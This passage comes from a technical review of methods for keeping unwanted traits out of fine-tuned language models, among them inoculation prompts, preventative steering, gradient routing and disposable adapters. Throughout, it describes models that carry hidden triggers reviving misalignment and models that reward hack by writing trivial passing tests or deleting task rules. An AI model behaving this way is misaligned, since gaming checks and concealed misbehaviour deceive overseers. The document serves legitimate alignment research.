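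The undefended model's score is close to the top of the scale, where the same underlying change moves a score less. Converting the scores to log-odds, ln(x/(100 − x)), roughly corrects for this. In log-odds, the undefended model's score fell by 0.7, the steered model's by 2.3 and the prompted model's by 3.6, so the difference between the models remains.

In the real models, the defences seem to have removed mostly the part of the trait that carries over to other system prompts, leaving a part that depends on the training prompt. The toy model doesn't predict this, because its cue accounts for the same share of whatever the weights learn, with or without steering. The result could be good news for a deployed model, provided that its system prompt differs from the one in training. But testing under a new system prompt can make a defence look more complete than it is.

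The random vector again had about the same effect as no defence, with a drop of 5.3 points. Sycophancy prompts, which had given partial protection, showed a drop of 51.1 points. Grant and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a partial conditionalizing effect and use it to reconcile their results with those of Riché and Warncke.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

If the model has learned a link between a cue and a trait, other prompts that resemble the cue might also trigger the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation prompt. When given system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", these models sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure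 code. The misalignment rate reached 31% across the prompts they tried.

A prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can still trigger the trait. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." The 90 questions and the test questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, 31% of answers to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler". In nine of ten inoculated models, almost none did when there was no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, nearly all did, a higher rate than without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The results varied widely between seeds, and with a different inoculation prompt, only close imitations of it brought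 the persona back.

The table gives the rates of misaligned answers when the researchers restored the training prompt or, for the first two rows, used a similar request for teaching material. The "false answers" are confident wrong answers to trivia questions.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code requested for teaching | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | 7.1% |
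| GPT-4.1 | Answers matching Hitler's biography | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | False answers written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | False answers written by GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | False answers written by Qwen3-32B | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same kind of answers, with written reasoning | 3.1% |

The two GPT-4.1 rows for false answers connect conditionalization with explaining away. The model wrote its own false answers under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt already accounted for most of what it then trained on. That left less error for training to attach to the prompt, and conditional misalignment roughly halved. In tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment was higher when the training answers were less probable to the model. But for Qwen3-32B, training on its own answers didn't help much.

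The benefit of reasoning is less clear than it looks from the last two rows. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same answers before training, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so the content of the reasoning can account only for the further fall to 3.1%.

Models also tie misalignment to cues without any of these interventions. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers 20% of the time normally and 65% of the time when the prompt evokes coding. When Dubiński and colleagues trained it on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, it was almost never misaligned on standard questions, but asking it to format its answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%. Finding a trigger in an inoculated model therefore doesn't show that inoculation caused it. Showing that requires a comparison with a model trained without the intervention and tested with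 the same prompt.

It is hard to guess from a prompt's wording whether it will work as a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) instead compared prompts by the hidden states they produce. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against emergent misalignment from five kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment rate averaged 1.2% with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For each of many other prompts, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer and computed its cosine similarity with the average hidden state of the inoculated training examples.

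This hidden-state similarity predicted the ranking of prompts by misalignment, with a correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. A standard measure of how similar the prompt texts are in meaning reached 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on inoculation against capital letters, hidden-state similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity gave slightly negative ones. These results are only correlational, and the prompts also included direct requests for bad advice, which could produce both a similar hidden state and bad answers without any link learned in training.

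Riché and colleagues propose a measure that corrects for this. For a test prompt P and a neutral prompt N, let T be the rate of the unwanted trait. The strength of the trigger is

[T(P, trained) − T(N, trained)] − [T(P, original) − T(N, original)]

If P raises the trait from 2% to 30% in the trained model and from 0% to 25% in the original, the strength is only 3 percentage points (28 minus 25). The correction matters because direct requests brought out the trait after every method in their experiments, and to a lesser extent even after fine-tuning on harmless data. They suspect that fine-tuning itself weakens the model's refusals. After inoculation prompting, the trait also appeared under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation adapters largely avoided this. The quarantine marker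 had a similar problem, since prompts resembling the fine-tuning prompts raised misalignment even without it.

A developer who knows the cue can try to train away its link to the trait. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, collected inoculated models' answers without the inoculation prompt, then trained the models to give the same answers with it. They did this for three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, each on three harmful datasets. Misalignment fell to nearly zero when the prompt was restored, and it also fell under paraphrases and indirect references to the training persona. The evaluation used only eight questions with five answers each. The models may also have learned to disregard such prompts while keeping the trait, and a trigger too different from the training cue could still bring it out.

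### Can a steering vector be a cue?

No user can type a steering vector into a prompt. Riché and colleagues similarly argue that their adapters can't act as triggers at deployment because they are absent then. But a steering vector works by changing the residual stream, which a prompt also changes. If a prompt produced nearly the same activations as the vector did in training, the later layers would respond in nearly the same way.

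Only the later layers could have learned to tie the trait to the steering vector. Grant and colleagues add the vector after layer 20 of 28, so the first 20 layers compute the same thing with or without it, whereas a prompt reaches every layer. One way to test for this link is to freeze the last eight layers during training with steering. If the protection remains, the link can't explain it.

The experiment with capital letters is the best sign that such a link forms. At ε = 3, steering cut the capitals from 98.5% to 11.5%, although an evil vector should not itself produce capital letters. The vector may have interfered with learning them, or the model may have learned to write capitals only when the vector was present. Adding the vector back at test time would distinguish these explanations, because the capitals would return only if the model had tied them to the vector.

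Other evidence suggests that the model doesn't just tie the trait itself to a cue. With the evil vector present, training pushed against the evil direction from the start, whereas linking the trait to the vector would require strengthening that direction there. In the toy model with a cue pathway and s = 1.5, that pathway ends at −0.25, so the cue suppresses the trait. Steering also weakened traits that the model already had. A new link to the vector wouldn't do that, because the old trait would still be active without the vector.

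Few studies have tested steered or ablated models directly. Riché and colleagues also ran their search for triggers on models trained with preventative steering and CAFT. They report similar conclusions but don't discuss either method separately, so this is weak evidence that either one avoids hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues left preventative steering out of their study. The only cue shown to affect a steered model is the ordinary system prompt from its training.

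Kwon and colleagues' method could narrow the gap. A researcher could record the original model's hidden states with the vector added, find the prompts that come closest to them, and try those prompts on both the original and the steered model. If steering had overshot its target, the steered weights would work against the trait, and the prompts should bring out less of it in the steered model than in the original. If the model had tied the trait to the vector, they should bring out more. But natural prompts may not come close enough. When Grant and colleagues replaced their prompts with vectors measured from those prompts, the gradients matched only loosely, so a prompt and its vector may put the model in rather different states.

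With ablation, the cue would be that the component in the chosen subspace is always zero during training. A prompt could imitate this only by bringing that component near zero at the ablated layers. That would take an unusual prompt for a direction like Grant and colleagues' evil vector, whose component is usually far from zero, but ordinary text might do it for a direction whose component is usually small.

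## Can the unwanted trait be collected in a part that is thrown away?

If training will store a trait in the weights, a trainer can choose in advance which weights will hold it and delete those weights before deployment. An inoculation adapter is a set of weights that already produces the trait. The trainer freezes it, so the other weights have less to learn. In gradient routing, the disposable weights start without the trait and keep learning throughout training, and the trainer decides which examples can update the rest of the model. Trainers hope the disposable weights will absorb the trait, meaning that they learn what the remaining weights would otherwise learn.

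Suppose the toy model also has a disposable pathway a with a gain of 5, so that y = p + q + a, and that a has already reached 0.8. If the trainer freezes a there, the error starts at 0.2 and training ends at p = 0.16 and q = 0.04. If a can keep learning, it takes half of the remaining error, and training ends at p = 0.08, q = 0.02 and a = 0.9. Both versions protect by explaining away, and the trainable one also absorbs. But it would absorb wanted behaviour just as readily, as the cue pathway did, so the trainer needs labels for at least some of the unwanted examples.

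### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. For a layer's activations h, they choose a mask m with one entry per neuron and compute

h′ = m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ sg(h)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and sg(·) again marks a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant. The two terms add up to h, so the prediction doesn't change. In the backward pass, the gradient at each neuron is multiplied by its entry in m, so an entry of 0 stops the example from updating the weights that feed that neuron. Casademunt's gradients-only ablation does the same thing to a subspace, but with one mask for all the data. Gradient routing uses different masks for different examples.

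Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and masked the gradient wherever the next word was "California", so that in the middle layers those positions could update only the first entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had masked the gradient only for "California".

To remove knowledge from a model, the trainer adds extra neurons to some layers, trains the model while routing the labelled examples to those neurons, and then deletes the neurons. One test used children's stories, and the knowledge to remove was what the model would learn from stories about trees and forests. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of that knowledge than data filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains on the rest. Filtering leaves the unlabelled stories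 in the training data, so the model still learns from them what the trainer wanted to keep out.

Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features in the extra neurons. Those neurons stay active on every story, so their features also help predict the unlabelled forest stories. This lowers the error on those stories, so training pushes the other weights less strongly towards the same features. So far this is explaining away, with a supply that training builds. They add that absorption may also strengthen the features that cause it, whereas a frozen supply can't become stronger.

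A comparison with DEMix, an older design with a separate module for each kind of text, supports the first part. In DEMix only one module per layer is active at a time, so the forest module can't help with unlabelled forest stories. Deleting that module removed the knowledge only when the researchers had labelled every forest story.

Deleting neurons can also damage the rest of the model. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to chosen neurons, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal was selective only after a short repair on ordinary text, when the increases, measured after retraining on two virology examples, were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text.

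### Missing labels and larger models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. Masking activation gradients stops gradient from reaching earlier layers through the masked neurons, but the weights that take input from those neurons still learn. In the newer version, labelled unwanted examples update only a small set of dedicated weights. Examples known to be good run with the dedicated weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other examples update all the weights.

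Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, then deleted the weights meant to hold the Spanish. They measured how much Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights by estimating how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to predict Spanish equally well. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Under data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on all the unlabelled Spanish. Larger models leaked less, across sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters.

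In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge, but used about 5% more compute. Relearning the biology took 350 fine-tuning steps, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned it after training. This suggests that the knowledge was largely absent from the remaining weights.

Low leakage could mean either that the dedicated weights absorbed the unlabelled Spanish or that they merely left little error for the other weights to correct. Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a trained model by switching off all masks and measuring the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly updated the dedicated weights, as expected if they had absorbed it. But Spanish updated the other weights only slightly less than English did. The researchers suspect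 that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, pretrained much larger models, of up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. With complete labels, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. In a test with 800-million-parameter models, half the data had no labels. With the modules deleted, the routed model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training compute, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested that directly.

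*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It used gradient masks to confine learning from repeated text to one set of neurons and learning from all other text to another. The masked model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the neurons for repeated text were deleted, and deleting them hurt its general performance more as training went on. The remaining neurons had presumably come to depend on them. Switching off the dedicated weights on good examples, as Shilov and colleagues do, should reduce that dependence.

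### Routing behaviour that only a few labels describe

A trait may be harder to separate from the rest of the model than knowledge such as Spanish or virology. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend. They worked mainly with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn more reward. Their model has two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. An answer that a monitor flags as a hack updates only the adapter to be deleted, with twice the usual gradient. All other answers update both.

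In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both a solution and a test for it. It earned full reward if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by returning a trivial test that always passes or by removing the rule that each number may appear only once. The monitor caught only the trivial tests. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped returning trivial tests and removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. With routing, the full model returned trivial tests in up to 38% of its answers, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted the disposable adapter. With two adapters and no routing, the remaining model still cheated about 22% of the time. Inoculation prompts and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and those models solved fewer problems honestly.

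The model was already earning its reward through trivial tests, so it never took up the undetected hacks, and neither adapter had to learn them. Ward and colleagues call this pre-empting exploration, and it explains the result without absorption. It can't happen in supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers are fixed, so their supervised experiment with Qwen3-32B is a better test of absorption. Half of the training data showed reward hacking on coding tasks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those examples.

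After routing and deletion, the model never hacked on 99 new tasks, even though the prompt told it to. The original model hacked on about 30% of them, and so did a model trained only on honest solutions. The routed model may have overcorrected. Its disposable adapter was also active on honest training examples, where it made hacking too likely, and the remaining weights could have learned to counteract that effect.

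The same experiment included an inoculation adapter, trained on the labelled hacks and then frozen while a second adapter learned from the rest of the data. It did worse than routing, which suggests that the routed model is protected by more than the explaining away that a frozen adapter provides. But each method was trained only once, and most methods were hard to tell apart without the prompt to hack. In exploratory tests on small models, the gradients didn't divide clearly between the two adapters as they had for Shilov and colleagues. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak.

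### Supplying the trait with frozen weights

Inoculation adapters don't need absorption. In one of their nine setups, Riché and colleagues try to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in French from training data in which every answer also gives dangerous advice. The data are Turner and colleagues' extreme-sports answers, which GPT-4.1 translated into French.

The researchers take 5,000 ordinary conversations on other subjects and have another model rewrite the assistant's answers to be grossly misaligned. They train a LoRA adapter on these conversations and freeze it, then attach a second, untrained adapter and train that one on the French extreme-sports answers. With the first adapter attached, the model already tends to give harmful answers but is no more likely than before to write French, so French makes up more of what remains to learn. They then discard the first adapter and test the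 model on 48 questions unrelated to sports. The model is less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompts and answers in French about as often.

The starting loss supports the explaining-away account, because in most of the nine setups it was lower with the inoculation adapter attached than in undefended training. The random adapter gave no protection, and adapters for the wrong trait gave much less than the right one, so attaching just any frozen weights isn't enough.

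The trait an adapter has learned matters more than the data used to train it. In six setups, the researchers also trained an adapter on the same questions as the task data, with answers that showed only the unwanted trait. It suppressed the trait no better than the adapter trained on unrelated conversations. A trainer could therefore prepare one adapter against misalignment and reuse it for different tasks.

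### Letting the adapter switch itself down

The basic adapter suppresses the unwanted trait strongly, but the model also learns less of the wanted one. One likely reason is that the adapter acts on every token, including those where the trait is of no use for predicting the text. Riché and colleagues therefore tried adding a gate. If the frozen adapter of rank r normally adds BAx to the computation for an input x, the gated version adds

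B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

The function σ keeps each of the r entries of g between 0 and 1, so the gate can turn down parts of the adapter for each token separately. A and B stay frozen. The gate starts half open, and W and b learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter so that the gate settles early.

A second version uses complementary gates, which multiply the inoculation adapter's components by g and the task adapter's by 1 − g. If g is 0.8 at a token, the task adapter contributes a fifth of its usual output there, and the gradient it receives through that output also shrinks to a fifth. At deployment the researchers remove the gates, so the task adapter acts at full strength. That may be why this version retains more of both the wanted and unwanted traits.

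### Looking for hidden triggers

Riché and colleagues also checked whether adapters leave hidden triggers, as inoculation prompts can. They tried system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt or mentioned the subject of the training data, in three setups where they knew that inoculation prompts create such triggers. In the misalignment setups, each model gave 1,920 answers per prompt.

The basic adapter produced no new triggers. In one setup, the trait was slightly more common on average under prompts that shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, but those prompts also slightly increased it in the original model. The gated adapter produced a few weak triggers in one setup. The complementary gates produced clear triggers in two setups, though these were much weaker than the ones inoculation prompts produced.

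The researchers discard both the basic adapter and the gated adapters before deployment, so discarding alone can't explain why the basic adapter left no new triggers. With a gate, the frozen adapter supplies more of the trait in some contexts than in others. The task adapter may then learn the trait for contexts where the gate was nearly closed, and a prompt that recreates such a context would bring out the trait.

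A handwritten list of prompts can miss triggers that nobody thought of, so the researchers also ran an automated audit with Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another. In two setups, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed not to ask for the trait directly, held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four models. These models came from undefended training, an inoculation prompt, the basic adapter and the gated adapter. The researchers then pooled the 50 prompts that had drawn the most harmful answers from each model and tested every model on the whole pool. These prompts did not make either adapter-trained model significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much reduced. The audit left out the version with complementary gates, where triggers were most likely.

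### Nine setups compared

The comparison in *BLOCK-EM* rewarded methods for keeping the narrow bad behaviour. Riché and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid rewarding this. It has nine setups, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each, the wanted trait is something harmless, such as French, technical vocabulary or academic references, that should carry over to new questions, so a method that limits all generalisation scores badly. The wanted trait is scored from 0 (the original model) to 1 (a model trained on clean data). For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after training with no defence.

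The table gives the order of the leading methods on average.

| Method | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Retention of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation adapter | Strongest | Less than with steering or prompts |
| Gated adapter | Stronger than with steering | About the same as with steering |
| Complementary gates | About the same as with steering | About the same as in undefended training |
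| Preventative steering | Stronger than with prompts | Less than with prompts |
| Inoculation prompts | Weaker than with steering | About the same as in undefended training |

CAFT did worse overall than the methods in the table. KL regularization came last. It penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities on neutral text, so it resists the spread of French as much as the spread of misalignment.

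The confidence intervals are wide enough that the adapters' average advantage could be small, and the order of the methods changed considerably between setups. Some choices favoured the adapters' rivals. The researchers made only one basic adapter per setup, but they used the best of three variants for both prompts and steering in four setups, and the best of three penalty strengths for KL regularization in all nine. Other choices hurt the rivals. Three of the nine setups use traits that a prompt can't reliably bring out, which lowers the average for inoculation prompts. CAFT used directions derived from the inoculation adapter, which isn't how Casademunt and colleagues chose theirs. The ranking therefore justifies including adapters in a comparison on one's own task, but not yet preferring them everywhere.

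### Does the model have to know that the behaviour is allowed?

Inoculation adapters also bear on a different explanation of inoculation prompts, which is that they work by changing how the model understands its situation. When a flawed training environment rewards cheating, a model that learns to cheat against its developer's wishes might come to see itself as dishonest in general. If the prompt says that cheating is expected there, the model can cheat without drawing that conclusion. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended telling models during training that exploiting a flawed reward is expected and compatible with being broadly aligned.

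An inoculation adapter makes the model more likely to misbehave without indicating that anyone approves, and it still protects the model. So permission isn't necessary for this kind of protection, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

Prompts don't need to grant permission to work in supervised fine-tuning either. Tan and colleagues compared four prompts for training on insecure code. A general prompt about a malicious assistant reduced emergent misalignment, and so did a specific one stating that the model's code often has a subtle error. Both describe the behaviour without saying that it is acceptable. A placebo worded much like the specific prompt, but with no mention of an error, didn't help, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

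In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice". Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. Being called Alice doesn't permit anything, so the prompt must have worked by making capitals more likely. They also produced emergent misalignment by training on odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The malicious-assistant prompt substantially reduced this misalignment, although the training answers contained nothing that needed permission.

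The best reply comes from reinforcement learning in production environments, where the model writes its own answers and may reason about the task and how it will be graded. An accurate description of the situation could therefore matter more. According to Riché and colleagues' summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompts in this setting to reduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, even though the model still learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues compared five additions to the system prompt and found that their meaning mattered. Unlike an evil adapter, which supplies malice, a prompt that calls hacking acceptable may weaken the link between hacking and malice, so that learning to hack no longer strengthens the broader trait. Betley and colleagues' requests for insecure code for teaching purposes could work the same way.

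But a prompt's meaning also determines how much hacking it brings out, so a difference between prompts doesn't by itself show that permission matters. Ward and colleagues' disposable adapter worked in reinforcement learning without giving permission, but they mainly measured hacking, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' result concerns the misalignment that follows from it. A direct test would compare prompts that permit hacking with prompts that merely describe it, matched for how much hacking they bring out before training, and would also train an inoculation adapter in the same environment. If permission matters, the permitting prompts should leave less broad misalignment than either the descriptive prompts or the adapter.

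## When do the methods fail, and which explanation predicts it?

The explanations mostly predict the same successes, so failures and side effects are better for telling them apart. In the table, "satisfied loss" is the simplest form of explaining away, in which the vector, prompt or adapter lowers the training loss and so leaves the weights less to learn. "Signal reversal" means a vector can overshoot, so training pushes against the trait. A dash means an explanation makes no clear prediction.

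| Condition | Satisfied loss | Signal reversal | Blocked pathway | Conditional learning | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't show the trait on request | Prompts fail, adapters work | A vector along the trait direction can still work | — | Any fixed prompt still works | Prompts failed in three setups, adapters worked, steering worked in two |
| The vector raises the training loss | No protection | Protection grows | — | — | Protection grew |
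| The data also teach something wanted | Lost only if the vector or prompt supplies it | Lost only if it overlaps with the vector | Lost if it needs the ablated directions | Lost along with the trait | About half lost at moderate strength, most at high strength |
| The data don't contain the trait | No change | Trait falls below its original level | No change | No change | Sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero |
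| The model already has the trait | No reduction | Reduction | No reduction | No reduction | Large reduction with steering, small with prompts |
| Training lasts longer | — | — | Trait returns if another route exists | — | Misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM |
| A test prompt resembles the training prompt | No more of the trait than in the original model | No more of the trait than in the original model | — | Trait returns | Trait returned after inoculation prompting |
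| Reinforcement learning rewards the trait | Prompts can speed up learning | Steering can't overshoot | Works until the model finds another route | Trait appears mainly with the prompt | Less broad misalignment, mixed results for the trait itself |

Misalignment returned in long BLOCK-EM runs, probably because the model rerouted it. It also returned after inoculation prompting when a test prompt resembled the training prompt.

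### Traits the model can't show on request

An inoculation prompt can bring out only behavior that the model already produces when told to. If the satisfied-loss explanation is right, prompts should fail when the model lacks an ability, refuses the request or doesn't reliably follow instructions. Riché and colleagues built a setup for each case and checked that the prompts brought out little of the unwanted trait before training.

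One experiment tested inoculation prompting when the model lacks the ability the prompt calls for. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher, with French as the wanted trait and the cipher as the unwanted one. The cipher moves each letter forward in the alphabet by (7 + i) mod 21 places, where i is the letter's position in its word, counting from zero, so "Bon" becomes "iww". The inoculation prompt states this rule, but the model can't apply it.

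Without a defense, the model learned the cipher slowly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. The inoculation prompt didn't prevent the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, gated or not, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although all the French in its training data was encoded. Explaining away accounts for this well, because the frozen adapter already did the encoding and the remaining weights mainly had to learn French.

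To test refusals, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that were written in capitals and contained hate speech. The original model refuses to write hate speech even when the prompt demands it. Inoculation prompting didn't suppress the hate speech, but the adapters did. To test weak instruction following, they used the 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2, which had no instruction training. Capitals were again the wanted trait, and sycophancy was the unwanted one. Only the adapters reduced sycophancy, and they reduced it only partly.

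The failure of the prompts is evidence against indiscriminate conditionalization. A fixed prompt accompanied the training examples in all three setups, so if any fixed pattern were enough, removing the prompt should have hidden the cipher and the hate speech. The failure doesn't rule out the selective form, which also requires the prompt to make the trait more likely from the start.

Preventative steering worked in two of the three setups. Only adapters worked on the base model, so those two must be the cipher and hate speech. The cipher result is odd because the steering vector came from a model that couldn't write the cipher. Such vectors usually come from comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. No pairs in these setups met that standard, so the researchers kept the 100 pairs with the largest difference in trait score for each pair of contrasting prompts.

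A vector made this way is unlikely to contain the cipher's rule. It may carry something vaguer, such as a tendency to write scrambled text, and training against that tendency could be enough to hold back the cipher, much as the pirate vector protected Qwen3-4B without making it talk like a pirate. But Riché and colleagues steered at a strength of 5, so the vector could also have made the cipher harder to learn for reasons unrelated to its direction. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

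Prompts can also fail for traits that a model is able to show. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found only one prompt that eventually worked, and it drew heavily on the prompt that had generated the training data. That fits explaining away, since such a prompt accounts for more of the data than a general description does. It is also a problem for a trainer who has only a rough idea of what to prevent. Wichers and colleagues recommend measuring, before training, how much of the trait a prompt brings out. However, in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they call the link between that measurement and the protection noisy, and report that training for more epochs sometimes weakened the protection.

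### When the vector makes the loss worse

Grant and colleagues found that the evil vector lowers the average loss on evil answers most at ε = 0.75 and raises it somewhere above ε = 1. Protection kept improving well beyond both strengths, with the final evil score falling from 91.7 without steering to 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. If a lower loss were what protects the model, protection would have been strongest at ε = 0.75. The inoculation prompts, by contrast, lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36.

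The two explanations are closer than this makes them look. The trainer adds εv at every token position t, so the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∂L/∂hₜ, v⟩

where L is the loss summed over tokens. The right-hand side is the total gradient along v. While it is negative, the signal is amplifying and a little more of the vector lowers the loss. When it turns positive, the signal is attenuating and more of the vector raises the loss. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at the strength where the total signal reverses. Grant and colleagues confirmed this on 44 curves, covering two vectors, two datasets and four prompt conditions. When they left the inoculation prompts in place and added the vector as well, the minimum moved from 0.75 to 0.25, which makes sense if the prompts had already supplied part of what the vector supplies.

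In the toy model, the loss is lowest at s = 1. At smaller values, the vector fills part of the gap between the model and the data, while at larger values it overshoots and training moves the model in the opposite direction. Satisfied loss and signal reversal therefore describe the same process at different values of s, and only the claim that protection requires a lower loss is wrong. That claim might still hold in a narrower form, a possibility Grant and colleagues leave open. The measured loss averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it could rise overall while falling on the few tokens that carry the evil content.

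### Wanted learning that disappears

To compare steering and prompts fairly, Grant and colleagues first measured how much each interferes with learning something harmless, writing in capitals. They rewrote the evil answers in capitals and trained models on them. On a separate set of calibration questions, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. They chose the smallest prompt bank that kept at least half of this rate (three prompts), and then the steering strength that came closest to that bank's rate.

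| Training | Letters in capitals | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 91.9 |
| Evil vector, ε = 2 | 50.8% | 37.5 |
| Bank of three evil prompts | 54.8% | 31.5 |

At these settings, neither defence is very selective. Steering left the model with 41% of the undefended evil score and 51% of the capitals, and the prompts left it with 34% and 55%. Many comparisons between the two methods use these strengths, at which both defences suppress about half of a harmless habit.

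Steering is more selective at lower strength. In the related experiment on how much a fixed prompt can capture, ε = 1 left nearly all the capitals, but between ε = 1 and ε = 3 the capitals fell much faster than the evil. In the toy model, the capitals couldn't fall faster than the evil if the evil vector simply contained a fixed share of "write in capitals". The measure may explain part of this. A model that begins an answer in capitals usually continues in capitals, so slightly weakening the habit could switch whole answers at once. The vector may also disturb learning in ways unrelated to either trait. Satisfied loss and signal reversal, as stated in the toy model, predict neither effect.

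The loss of wanted learning is easier to understand when the wanted and unwanted traits overlap. For a model, stating a true fact from after its training cutoff is much like stating an invented one, because its earlier training supported neither. Learning the true fact can therefore make the model more likely to invent facts. In the experiment that taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 recent facts, the researchers rewrote each fact as 20 question-and-answer conversations, trained the model on them, and then tested it on the facts with new wordings.

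The original model answered about 6% of these questions correctly, since it could guess some of the facts. Fine-tuning raised this to 93%. With steering during training at a strength of 1.25, which kept hallucination at its original level, accuracy rose to 79%. Steering away from hallucination at inference required a strength of 2.0 to keep hallucination at that level, and it cut accuracy to 37%. It also substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, while steering during training preserved it.

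The model lost 16% of what it had gained from fine-tuning when it was steered during training, and 64% when it was steered at inference. In the toy model, a 16% loss corresponds to a vector that supplies 16% of the wanted output. But the test counts refusals as wrong answers, so some of the loss may come from the model becoming more cautious and not stating facts it has learned. A multiple-choice version of the test would show how much of the loss is due to caution rather than missing knowledge.

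### Training data that don't contain the trait

A trainer won't always know whether the data teach a bad trait, and may steer just in case. In Chen and Arditi's experiments with clean data, steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero.

For the runs on the model's own answers, one can work out what training should do. Write p₀ for the original model's distribution over answers and p_v for the distribution of the model under training, with the vector added. If the training answers are ordinary samples from p₀, the expected loss is

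H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p_v)

The first term is the entropy of p₀, which training can't change. The second measures how far p_v is from p₀ and is zero if they are the same. Without a vector, the second term starts at zero, so on average there is nothing to learn. Adding a vector raises it above zero, and training can lower it only by changing the weights to counteract the vector. That change remains after the trainer removes the vector, and it makes the model less likely to show the trait.

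Satisfied loss alone predicts no change here, because there was no unwanted content to account for. Conditional learning also predicts no change, because if the weights had learned to counteract the vector only when it was present, removing it would have restored the original trait levels. The traits fell instead, so much of the correction must also apply without the vector.

A fall to zero is desirable if the trait is bad at any level, but a vector rarely encodes only one trait. The researchers measured MMLU and the three target traits, so they would have missed changes to most other tendencies. An obvious one to check is how often the model refuses harmful requests.

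### Side effects on safety

Tang and colleagues tested whether their steered models refused harmful requests, using HarmBench, StrongREJECT, and the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

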